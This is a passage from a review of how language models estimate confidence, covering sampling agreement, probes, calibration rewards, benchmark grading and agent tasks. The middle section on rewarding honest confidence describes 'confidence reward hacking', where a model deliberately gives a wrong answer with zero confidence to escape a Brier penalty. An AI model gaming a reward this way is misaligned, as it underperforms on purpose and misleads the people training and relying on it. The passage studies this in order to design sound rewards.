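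### A benchmark of 685,000 scientific answers

The main experiment by Müller and colleagues seems to contradict this. They tested agreement on 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models, all of which wrote out their reasoning. They used 250 questions from each of eight sets, drawn from seven science and mathematics datasets, one of which was used in an easy and a hard version. On the five multiple-choice sets, each model judged each of the four options separately, ten times, giving 10,000 answers per set. On the three arithmetic sets, each model attempted each question ten times, giving 2,500 answers per set. The total was 57,500 answers per model, except for one expensive model, for which they skipped 5,000. Average answer length ranged from 286 tokens on simple word problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

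Müller and colleagues applied four methods to the same stored answers, so differences between methods couldn't come from differences in the answers. Besides stated confidence and P(True), they tried claim-conditioned probability, which discounts differences in wording and then multiplies the token confidences. It still gave long answers confidences near zero. Only agreement among the ten final answers was well aligned with accuracy, and this held across model families and datasets. Its main drawback is the number of tokens it needs. Reasoning models averaged 4,194 tokens per answer on GPQA, so estimating one confidence from ten answers takes about 42,000 tokens.

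Müller and colleagues present this as an extension of Nakkiran and colleagues' findings, although the earlier findings showed that agreement was unreliable in these kinds of models. Differences in measurement may explain some of the conflict. About 87% of the 685,000 answers in Müller and colleagues' study were verdicts on a given option, while the models in Nakkiran and colleagues' study had to produce their own answers. Müller and colleagues also summarize calibration by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be perfect even if every confidence were 20 points too high. Their plots do show that confidence and accuracy align well, so agreement is the best supported of the four methods for questions with a definite answer. The evidence doesn't extend to essays or code, which the benchmark left out.

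### The same wrong answer every time

Suppose a model is asked five times for Ohio's capital in 1811 and answers "Columbus" every time. The entropy is 0 and the agreement is 1, but the answer is wrong. Agreement measures how concentrated a model's answers are, not whether they are correct. If the model makes the same mistake in every sample, taking 500 samples instead of five will not reveal it.

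In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers per question and separated the errors that stayed the same every time from those that varied. The table shows the AUROC of several methods for the small model Llama 3.1 8B on school science questions.

| Method | Errors that vary | Same error every time |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
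| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Same probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy did worse than chance at distinguishing repeated errors from correct answers. By definition, the model gives a repeated error in every sample, so the method rates it as more certain than correct answers on which the samples disagree. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many repeated ones. If that trend continues, repeated errors will make up a growing share of mistakes.

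Reasoning may add to the problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, each with the same weights in both conditions, and measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this probability was 0.51 with reasoning and 0.38 without. Reasoning raised it in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and two model sizes. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which the model got fewer than half its samples right, from 37% to 14% on average. Wrong answers became rarer but harder to detect from disagreement between samples, and taking the most common answer helped about as much in both conditions.

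In the smaller model, final answers with higher token probabilities were more likely to be correct when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on. An evaluator who calibrated the method in one mode and used it in the other would rank answers in the wrong order.

Comparing answers from different models can expose some errors that a single model repeats. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error every time, a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. The overlap may be greater elsewhere. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites an audit by Ding in which confident errors recurred across providers. Althoubi reports that in this audit, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. That figure is rough because the runs came from students on a graduate course, who didn't record the exact model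 versions.

### Probes on internal activations

Each layer of a model represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists, usually the one for the last token of the answer, and outputs a confidence. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. An evaluator finds the weights by fitting them to labeled answers. The probe then needs only one answer and almost no extra computation to estimate confidence, but using it requires access to the model's internals.

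*Semantic Entropy Probes* trains the probe to predict semantic entropy, so it needs no labels. The compute-heavy sampling is needed only during training, and afterwards the probe needs just a single answer. Since the probe learns to predict a measure of agreement between sampled answers, there is little reason to expect it to catch errors that the model repeats every time.

Probes trained on correctness labels are more likely to work, as the table above suggests. Tan, Sun and colleagues improved theirs by having a second language model read the answer and training another probe on that model's activations. Results depend a good deal on the setup. Damani and colleagues used a simpler probe on the last layer of their model and got an AUROC of only 0.55 on HotpotQA. Its Brier score was 0.24, slightly worse than if it had always given a confidence of 0.63, the model's accuracy. Training an entire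 second language model to predict correctness raised the AUROC to 0.66. A probe may also do worse on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on.

### Rewarding honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, software gives each a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. For problems with checkable answers, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so it doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately.

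Damani and colleagues subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model states a confidence q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is correct and q² if it is wrong, so on average it is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the squared difference is smallest when q equals p. The model therefore does best by stating the true probability. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper".

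If the Brier penalty is used alone, a model can avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. By comparison, an answer with probability p of being correct has an average penalty of p(1 − p) when the confidence is honest, or 0.24 for a 60% chance of being correct. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this behavior confidence reward hacking and found that it can arise when models train on real question sets.

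Adding a reward for correctness removes the incentive to give a wrong answer on purpose. If the model honestly reports its probability p of being correct, its average total reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which increases with p. But if a developer doubles the weight of the Brier penalty, the average becomes 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. On hard questions, the model would then gain by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues show that the combined reward prevents this only if the Brier penalty has a weight of at most 1.

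Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in this way on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Its ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the same model trained only on correctness, and its accuracy was almost the same (62% versus 63%). Its Brier score was 0.21, only modestly better than the 0.24 that a constant confidence of 0.62 would have scored. Most of the improvement came from no longer claiming near certainty about everything, and a smaller part came from telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.69).

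*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* reports that the same reward lowered the ECE of a newer model, Qwen3-8B, without improving its AUROC. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidences that the model produces, and this model hardly ever produced low ones. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on a wide range of confidences first. For each training question, they sampled 50 responses and gave each a target halfway between the overall success rate and the response's own label (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 were correct, the correct ones got a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. These targets average 0.6, the real success rate, but training on them also teaches the model to separate correct responses from wrong ones. This extra stage improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

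Asking an ordinary model how confident it is often produces a useless answer, but later work has shown that developers can train a model to give better estimates, at least on problems they can grade automatically.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way researchers grade models encourages false confidence. They asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. On a typical test, guessing would have been the right strategy. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, an answer with a probability p of being correct earns p points on average. Even a random date, with a 1 in 365 chance of being correct, therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know."

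When a benchmark gives no credit for "I don't know", a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits what it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no such credit. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

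p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if p, the model's chance of being right, is above the threshold t. The model should answer in that case and otherwise say "I don't know", which scores 0. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues give it as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) An answer with a 60% chance of being correct would lose 0.6 points on average, and one with an 80% chance would gain 0.2.

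This proposal is closely related to the Brier reward. Stating a confidence of c is equivalent to answering at every threshold below c and declining at every threshold above it. Tan, Lin and colleagues show that averaging the scores over all thresholds gives a reward that favors honest confidence. If each threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), the average is 2c − c² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

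The argument explains guessing better than it explains overconfidence. A model that guesses a birthday and adds that it is probably wrong gets the same mark as one that states the same guess with certainty, so ordinary grading neither punishes nor rewards honest doubt as long as the model gives an answer. The argument also leaves open how much of the problem would go away if benchmarks changed. Damani and colleagues found that changing only the reward made a large difference to calibration, which is some evidence that incentives matter, but their experiment concerned training rather than leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, which ignore how serious an error is and the many ways of hedging an answer.

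### Confidence in long answers

A single confidence score for a long answer is ambiguous. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* that 80% could mean an 80% chance that the whole answer is correct, or certainty that 80% of it is. They replace the single number with a probability for each possible grade. For example, a model might give its summary of a news story a 10% chance of scoring 3 out of 5, a 60% chance of scoring 4 and a 30% chance of scoring 5. An evaluator can then check whether 60% of summaries given these probabilities score 4.

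Huang and colleagues tried two ways of getting these probabilities, by having the model grade its answer repeatedly and by comparing the answer with other samples. On ambiguous factual questions, comparing samples gave a lower calibration error (18% against 29%). On news summaries, self-grading was far better (15% against 65%), probably because two good summaries can include different details, so disagreement between them isn't a sign of error. The models were from the GPT-3.5 generation, so the exact figures are out of date.

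Another approach is to split the answer into factual claims and score each one, for example by the share of other samples that support it. This shows a reader which sentences to check, but it can take a lot of computation. When Müller and colleagues tried to extract claims from scientific answers, they often got dozens or hundreds of trivial or irrelevant ones, and each needed a separate evaluation.

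Confidences for individual claims also don't determine the confidence for the whole answer. The company report with 20 claims had a 67% chance of containing no errors because the errors were independent. If the errors always occur together, for example because every figure comes from the same spreadsheet, the chance is 98%, the same as for a single claim. Confidences for the claims also don't account for omissions, since a report can leave out the company's bankruptcy even if all its claims are true.

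### Task calibration

For some tasks, only a small part of a long answer matters. *Task-Aware Calibration* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) maps free text to a short list of meanings chosen for the task. If a model is rating harmful content, "Very harmful, so five" and "Definitely a five" both become 5. If it is deciding whether to use a tool such as a search engine, every response becomes "use the tool", "ask for more information" or "decline". Sampling several responses gives a probability for each meaning. The model is task-calibrated if, among all requests for which it gives the same probabilities, the correct meanings occur in those proportions.

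Suppose that 60% of a model's responses to a request amount to "use the tool", 30% to "ask" and 10% to "decline". In labeled data, for requests with this split, using the tool was right 40% of the time, asking 50% and declining 10%. After correcting the probabilities, the software should choose "ask", which prevents ten mistakes per hundred such requests. Tomov and colleagues call the average gain from this correction, over all requests, the task calibration error. In their experiments, it predicted well how much the correction would improve a model's outputs, while ECE was mostly unrelated to the improvement.

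Tomov and colleagues stress that this doesn't help detect individual errors. All requests with the same split get the same corrected probabilities, so nothing distinguishes the half where "ask" is right from the half where it is wrong. The method also needs a list of meanings and labeled cases for each task, so it suits a recurring decision such as tool use better than a task nobody listed in advance.

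## Does calibration carry over to new kinds of task?

A developer can calibrate a model on graded mathematics problems and then release it to people who ask about leases and blood tests, where nobody has checked its confidence. Researchers have tested whether calibration carries over to new kinds of questions by comparing one model's calibration across several sets of questions, and by training a model's confidence on one set and testing it on another.

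Models that haven't been trained for calibration are often well calibrated on one set of questions and badly overconfident on another. Calibration training helps, even on questions quite unlike those used in training, but on unfamiliar topics the trained model's confidence is a poor indicator of errors it makes consistently.

### One model, six sets of questions

The 11 models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident by 9 points overall, but subtracting 9 points from every stated confidence would have made some results worse. The table shows accuracy and average stated confidence, in percent, for GPT-4o and for o3, a reasoning model from the same developer.

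| Question set | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | o3 accuracy | o3 confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia | 97 | 92 | 98 | 83 |
| SAT reading test | 93 | 79 | 98 | 76 |
| True-or-false trivia | 85 | 93 | 86 | 83 |
| Age at death | 55 | 60 | 54 | 54 |
| Judging supplied answers | 52 | 76 | 52 | 54 |
| LSAT logic puzzles | 36 | 86 | 97 | 82 |

(For the supplied answers, "accuracy" is the share that were correct, so it is the same for every model.)

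GPT-4o was underconfident by 14 points on the reading test and overconfident by 50 on the logic puzzles. The same puzzles were easy for o3, which was underconfident on them by 15 points. The error therefore depends on how hard the questions are for the particular model, as well as on their subject.

### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists call overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described it in people in 1977.

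Michael and colleagues favor a statistical explanation, regression to the mean, which doesn't depend on vanity or wishful thinking. Because confidence is only a noisy signal of accuracy, it drops less than accuracy does when a task gets harder. Suppose a model's accuracy and average confidence are both 80% over all tasks, and its confidence moves half as far as its accuracy. On a task where it is right 40% of the time, its average confidence is 60%, or 20 points too high. On a task where it is always right, its average confidence is 90%, or 10 points too low.

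The effect can occur without any overall bias, as with the model that gave a confidence of 0.7 on both state capitals and citations. From the effect, people can roughly predict that a model will be overconfident on a new kind of task if the task is harder than usual for it. But to make this prediction, they have to know how hard the task is for the model, which is much of what they wanted to learn from its confidence.

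Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, the test about age at death, to vary difficulty while keeping the kind of question the same. Its 808 questions use margins of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and each has an exact difficulty, based on the probability that the best possible guess is right. The difficulty is also apparent from the question, since it is clearly harder to predict a 25-year-old's age at death to within a year than an 80-year-old's to within 20.

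The models guessed ages about equally well, averaging a 48% to 55% chance of being right, compared with 57% for the best possible guesses. Their confidences differed much more. The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.04, while the six chat models averaged 0.15. The correlation between confidence and the real probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3, the most extreme chat model, hardly lowered its confidence as the questions got harder.

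These models date from 2024 and 2025, and some may have memorized the life tables. An automated check found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, but in only one of 751 answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7, another reasoning model, whose ECE was also 0.04. Memorization therefore can't explain the whole gap.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) compares six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base models. In 33 of 36 settings, the reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure. This was true even for factual questions, where the two groups had similar accuracy.

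Reasoning doesn't guarantee good calibration, though. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* reports that reinforcement learning on checkable answers made models extremely overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left them much better calibrated, even on data unlike the training data. The paper attributes the overconfidence to the tokens that give the final decision, which only copy a choice from the preceding reasoning. Michael and colleagues instead asked models to state their confidence, which may explain some of the difference.

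Models with similar accuracy can differ in calibration. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* reports experiments that weakened models in several ways, such as by shrinking them, damaging part of their memory or cutting their reasoning short. Models with comparable accuracy after these changes often had very different calibration, and some stayed highly confident after losing much of their ability. So an evaluator who knows a model's accuracy on a new task still has to measure its calibration on that task.

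### Confidence that hardly moves

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, found an even larger contrast between tasks. They asked 12 models for answers and confidences on SimpleQA (short factual questions), MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions) and AIME (competition mathematics). The models' ECE ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 on SimpleQA and from 0.03 to 0.14 on MedQA.

The results for GPT-4o suggest that its average confidence was high on every benchmark, even where its accuracy was low. Its better calibration on medical questions than on general-knowledge questions may therefore reflect higher accuracy, rather than a better sense of the limits of its medical knowledge. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. On MedQA, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 91% and an ECE of 0.04, so its average confidence was between about 88% and 95%. On SimpleQA, its accuracy was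 21% and its ECE was 0.71, so its average confidence was about 92% if it was overconfident at every level of confidence. The same calculation gives 86% for AIME, where it solved only 12% of the problems.

GPT-4o apparently gave a confidence of around 90% on every test, so it looked well calibrated on MedQA, where it is right about 90% of the time. A hospital that saw only the MedQA result might trust the model's confidence on rarer medical questions, where its accuracy could be far lower. The larger gpt-oss model adjusted its confidence more, averaging at most 71% on SimpleQA, but it answered only 12% of those questions correctly.

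ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They used 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions in four categories: spatial puzzles, exact calculations, recall of particular words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Random guessing with a confidence of 25% gives a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367.

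Nearly all the models were well calibrated on the calculations, which they usually got right. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial puzzles and word recall, yet slightly underconfident on the unknowable facts. Perhaps a question about a kiosk in Madrid is obviously unanswerable, while a question about a famous book prompts a plausible word. The best models were also underconfident on the unknowable facts, giving a confidence of about 25% but answering correctly considerably more often. This may be due as much to the questions as to the models, since some wrong options may have been easy to rule out. With 50 questions per category, all from one author, the benchmark can reveal only large differences between kinds of question.

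### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Developers can try to fix these problems by training models on graded answers. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what models learn from such training by teaching each of ten fairly small open-weight models to predict its accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The training adjusted a small set of extra weights and a probe that read the confidence from the model's activations.

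The experiments used general academic questions, medical questions and arithmetic, and tested the models on topics left out of training. For example, models trained on law, chemistry and nine other categories had to predict their accuracy in computer science, history and philosophy. The models chose an option without writing out their reasoning, so their accuracy on a question was the probability they gave to the right option.

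Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy on the test topics. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it rose for every model and dataset. Some of the gain may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of asking the models to state a number, because the comparison changed the measurement method as well as the training.

Yax and colleagues then checked whether the trained confidence followed accuracy or output consistency, which is related to accuracy. They measured consistency as one minus the normalized entropy of the model's probabilities, so it is 1 when one option has all the probability and 0 when all options are equally likely. The table shows four invented questions with four options each.

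| What the model does | Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the wrong options | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always answers correctly | 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Wavers between two options | 0.49 | 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| Nearly always makes the same error | 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.88 |

For these questions, the plot of consistency against accuracy is U-shaped. Consistency is high when the model is nearly always correct, low at intermediate accuracy, and high again when the model nearly always makes the same mistake. If a model's confidence follows its consistency, confidence plotted against accuracy is also U-shaped.

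The trained models produced this U on the academic and medical questions. For one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, confidence on the held-out medical topics correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence matched accuracy well on questions the model usually got right, but was far too high on many the model always got wrong. It also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess. To predict a lower accuracy, the model would need some sign that its preferred option was wrong, and if it could use such a sign when answering, it would presumably choose a different option.

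On unfamiliar topics, a trained confidence estimate may therefore miss the same errors that repeated sampling misses, such as a model always naming Columbus as Ohio's capital in 1811. Probes trained on correctness caught many repeated errors in the tests by Tan, Sun and colleagues, but the results of Yax and colleagues give reason to doubt that they would still do so on questions very different from the training questions.

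The training still helped on new topics. Consistency is a reasonable guide to accuracy when a model knows a subject well, because most of its consistent answers are then correct. A correlation of 0.81 is far better than the untrained models achieved. But, as with the results of Müller and colleagues, a high correlation doesn't guarantee good calibration.

### Familiar questions and unfamiliar ones

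On the arithmetic test, by contrast, confidence tracked accuracy more closely than it tracked consistency. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Averaged over all ten models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.27 higher than the correlation with consistency on arithmetic, but 0.12 lower on the academic and medical questions.

Yax and colleagues suspected that the arithmetic test was simply closer to its training data. The test consisted of easy multiplications, and the models had trained on easy additions and harder multiplications. To check, they tested every trained model on all the datasets. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but followed consistency on academic and medical questions. The confidence of models trained on academic or medical questions followed consistency everywhere, including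 on arithmetic.

The same held for individual questions. For each of 38,581 test questions, the researchers measured the distance to the 100 most similar training questions, using a separate model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The greater the distance, the closer confidence was to consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

Yax and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of self-knowledge. A model can detect how concentrated its own answers are on any question, so that ability carries over to new topics. It can also learn how accurate it is on particular topics, such as algebra or geography, but this doesn't help with a topic it has never seen. The order of learning fits this account, because confidence tracked the consistency of the model's answers early in training and tracked its accuracy on individual training questions only later.

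The probe sat at the end of the network, where the model has nearly computed its answer, so it might just have been reading the answer probabilities. With a probe halfway through the network, overall correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55. Confidence still followed consistency, but most of the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic disappeared.

The study tested small models, compressed to save memory, that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning. A large model that writes out its reasoning may detect some errors that these models could not, because it has more chances to do so.

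### Reasoning tasks and copying tasks

Besides distance, the kind of work a task involves may matter. *Confidence is Not Universal*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that confidence training depends on whether a task requires reasoning, where a model has to work out the answer, or retrieval and copying, where it has to find the answer and reproduce it.

Training models' confidence on some reasoning tasks improved their calibration on others, often without lowering accuracy and sometimes while raising it. The models also began to check their own work and to vary the length of their reasoning with their confidence. Training on retrieval tasks carried over to other retrieval tasks, but not to reasoning tasks. Training across the two kinds of task made both calibration and accuracy worse.

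The paper's explanation is that confidence means something different in each family of tasks. When asked how much notice a lease requires, a model may quote the wrong clause. When asked what the rent will be after three increases, it may find the right clause but get the arithmetic wrong. A model that has learned to judge how likely it is to make one kind of error hasn't necessarily learned to do so for the other.

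Separating uncertainty about the reasoning from uncertainty about the location of the evidence allowed confidence to carry over between the families with supervised fine-tuning alone.

Many jobs involve both risks. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of finding the right tax rule for a home office and, if it finds the rule, an 80% chance of applying it correctly. The right confidence in the answer is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so either number alone would be too high. If most tasks can be broken down like this, developers might be able to calibrate a few components instead of thousands of task types. The components are less clear for tasks such as writing a wedding speech.

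### Training that did carry over

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 benchmarks, then tested the models' confidence on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. In one version they removed the answer options, so the models had to write their own answers. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat simpler methods, and the benefit of more data tapered off after about 5,000.

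The training data contained almost no social science, but the models' confidences were about as good in that subject as in others. Calibration also carried over between multiple-choice and written answers, although going from multiple choice to written was harder. The models gave lower confidence to questions with no known answer.

Kapoor and colleagues found that a probe on an unchanged model did not carry over well from multiple choice to written answers. Adjusting the model's weights worked better, as long as a penalty kept its predictions close to the original model's. The penalty reduced the average ECE from 0.30 to 0.11.

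They also tested whether the models had only learned which topics were difficult. They replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels, so that only the question could help predict the label. Models trained this way did surprisingly well, about as well as the probe, but clearly worse than models trained on the real answers. The latter had therefore learned both which questions were hard and something about whether an answer fitted its question. Mistral predicted Llama 2's errors better than Llama 2 did, so some of this knowledge was not specific to one model.

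*CALIBER* tested transfer between less similar tasks, from mathematics to science and trivia. The model states its confidence before reasoning, when the target is the share of its attempts at the problem that succeed, and again after answering, when the target is whether that particular answer is correct. Two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, were trained only on mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table shows results for the larger model's confidence after answering.

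| Test set | Accuracy after training | ECE before training | ECE after training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New mathematics problems | 82% | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58% | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 57% | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The GPQA result is strong evidence that calibration can carry over, because the ECE was almost as low as on mathematics and confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. On SimpleQA the improvement was large, but a smaller hard-easy effect remained. The model's average confidence was still around 45%, although only 5% of its answers were correct.

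ECE alone can exaggerate how well calibration transfers. The 7-billion-parameter model's ECE on GPQA fell from 0.42 to 0.09, but its AUROC was only 0.59, close to chance. Its Brier score was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have had by giving every answer a confidence of 38%, its accuracy on that test. Training had lowered the model's confidence to a more suitable level but had done little to help it distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The lower confidence is still useful to someone who doesn't know the model's accuracy in advance.

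Good calibration on the training task doesn't guarantee good calibration on other tasks. In one experiment, the researchers swapped the two targets, training the model's confidence after answering to predict the overall success rate and its confidence before reasoning to predict whether the single answer was correct. The swap barely changed the smaller model's ECE on new mathematics problems (0.024 with the swap and 0.028 without it), but on SimpleQA the ECE was 0.53 with the swap and 0.30 without it.

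### Why the studies disagree

The optimistic and pessimistic results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different methods. Kapoor and colleagues trained on a mixture of 16 benchmarks, while Yax and colleagues trained each model on a single dataset. A broad mixture probably contains something similar to most test questions, even when almost none of its questions are labelled with the same subject, just as easy multiplication was similar to the other arithmetic. Kapoor and colleagues also gave the model its answer to judge, whereas Yax and colleagues asked for a prediction before there was an answer to examine.

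The type of task can explain some of the rest. *CALIBER* began with mathematics and did best on graduate-level science, which also requires reasoning. Its training also carried over to TriviaQA, but this doesn't contradict the separation between reasoning and copying, because recalling a fact from memory is different from finding it in a long contract. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of base models suggests that it also matters how easily a model can predict its likely answers before it starts writing. This is much easier when the question asks for a capital city than when it requires a long calculation.

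The studies also measure different things. A confidence score that tracks how consistently the model gives the same answer can have a good AUROC and, after rescaling, a low ECE, provided the model makes most of its errors on only some attempts. Neither Kapoor and colleagues nor *CALIBER* reported separately on errors the model repeats every time, so their results do not show whether training helps with those errors on new tasks.

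Even for the same answer, a model's confidence can differ depending on how it is measured. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, note that an answer's token probability depends on the text before it. They kept each answer, stated confidence and label fixed and varied only how they measured the scores. Wu and colleagues found that asking Llama 3.3 for three candidate answers with probabilities, instead of one answer with a confidence, greatly reduced its overconfident errors on SimpleQA.

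Wu and colleagues also proposed a measure, the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), that is much stricter about confident errors than ECE. It uses the same penalty for wrong answers as the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, t/(1 − t) at a confidence threshold of t, and gives every threshold equal weight. A correct answer with confidence s then earns s points, and a wrong one earns

s + ln(1 − s)

BAS subtracts 1.4 points for a wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.9, and 3.6 points for one given with 0.99. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had almost the same ECE (0.68 and 0.69), but their BAS was −2.97 and −1.26. Llama 3.3 gave more wrong answers with a confidence close to 1. For someone who acts without checking whenever a model seems certain, the number of such answers matters more than the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

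When Wu and colleagues used labeled SimpleQA answers to correct Llama 3.3's confidences, its ECE fell from 0.68 to 0.02. Its BAS rose to only 0.02, and a model that declines every question scores 0. The corrected confidences closely matched the model's accuracy, but they still identified very few answers worth relying on.

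## Confidence in long jobs done by agents

An agent is a model that works through a job in steps, such as opening files, running commands and reading the results. A coding agent may take dozens of steps to fix one bug, and the person who asked for the fix mostly cares whether the bug is gone. The methods used for single answers can also estimate confidence in each step, but it is hard to combine those estimates into one confidence for the whole job.

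### How errors add up

If a job takes 100 steps, each step has a 99% chance of going right, and errors are independent, the chance of getting through without an error is

0.99^100 = 0.37

If a job has 100 independent steps that must all succeed, its chance of success is 13% at 98% per step, 37% at 99%, and 90% at 99.9%. An error of one percentage point in the confidence for each step would be an excellent result on any of the question sets above, but here it can make the confidence for the whole job wrong by more than 20 points.

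The formula assumes that a single error ruins the job. In practice, an agent may see a test fail and try again. If it repairs nine out of ten errors, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and the job succeeds 90% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, attributes models' growing ability to complete long tasks partly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

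Errors also tend to cluster in certain jobs. Suppose half of an agent's 100-step jobs are in familiar code, where 99.9% of steps go right, and half are in unfamiliar code, where 98.1% do. The average is still 99%, but 53% of jobs succeed, compared with 37% if every step had a 99% chance of going right. A job's chance of success is 90% in familiar code and 15% in unfamiliar code, so neither 53% nor 37% is the right confidence for any single job.

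A step is often neither right nor wrong. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) points out that a long job usually has many valid routes, so the only clear label is whether the whole job succeeded.

### Before, during and after

An estimate of the agent's chance of success made before the job can use only the instructions and perhaps the files, and it helps someone decide whether to hand the job over. During the job, an estimate can also use the agent's actions and their results, and a low estimate could be a reason to stop early. Afterwards, it can also use the finished product, though often nobody has judged that product yet. We might expect confidence to become more reliable as this information builds up.

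Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found little sign of this in 100 difficult coding tasks. For each task, a second copy of the model that did the work estimated the chance of success. Before the work, it could read the code but not run it. Later it saw part of the agent's work, and at the end it saw the finished patch. It never saw the results of the tests that decided the outcome. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average estimates, in percent.

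| Model | Solved | Before | Halfway | After | After, told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35 | 70 | 63 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 80 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 37 | 61 | 47 |

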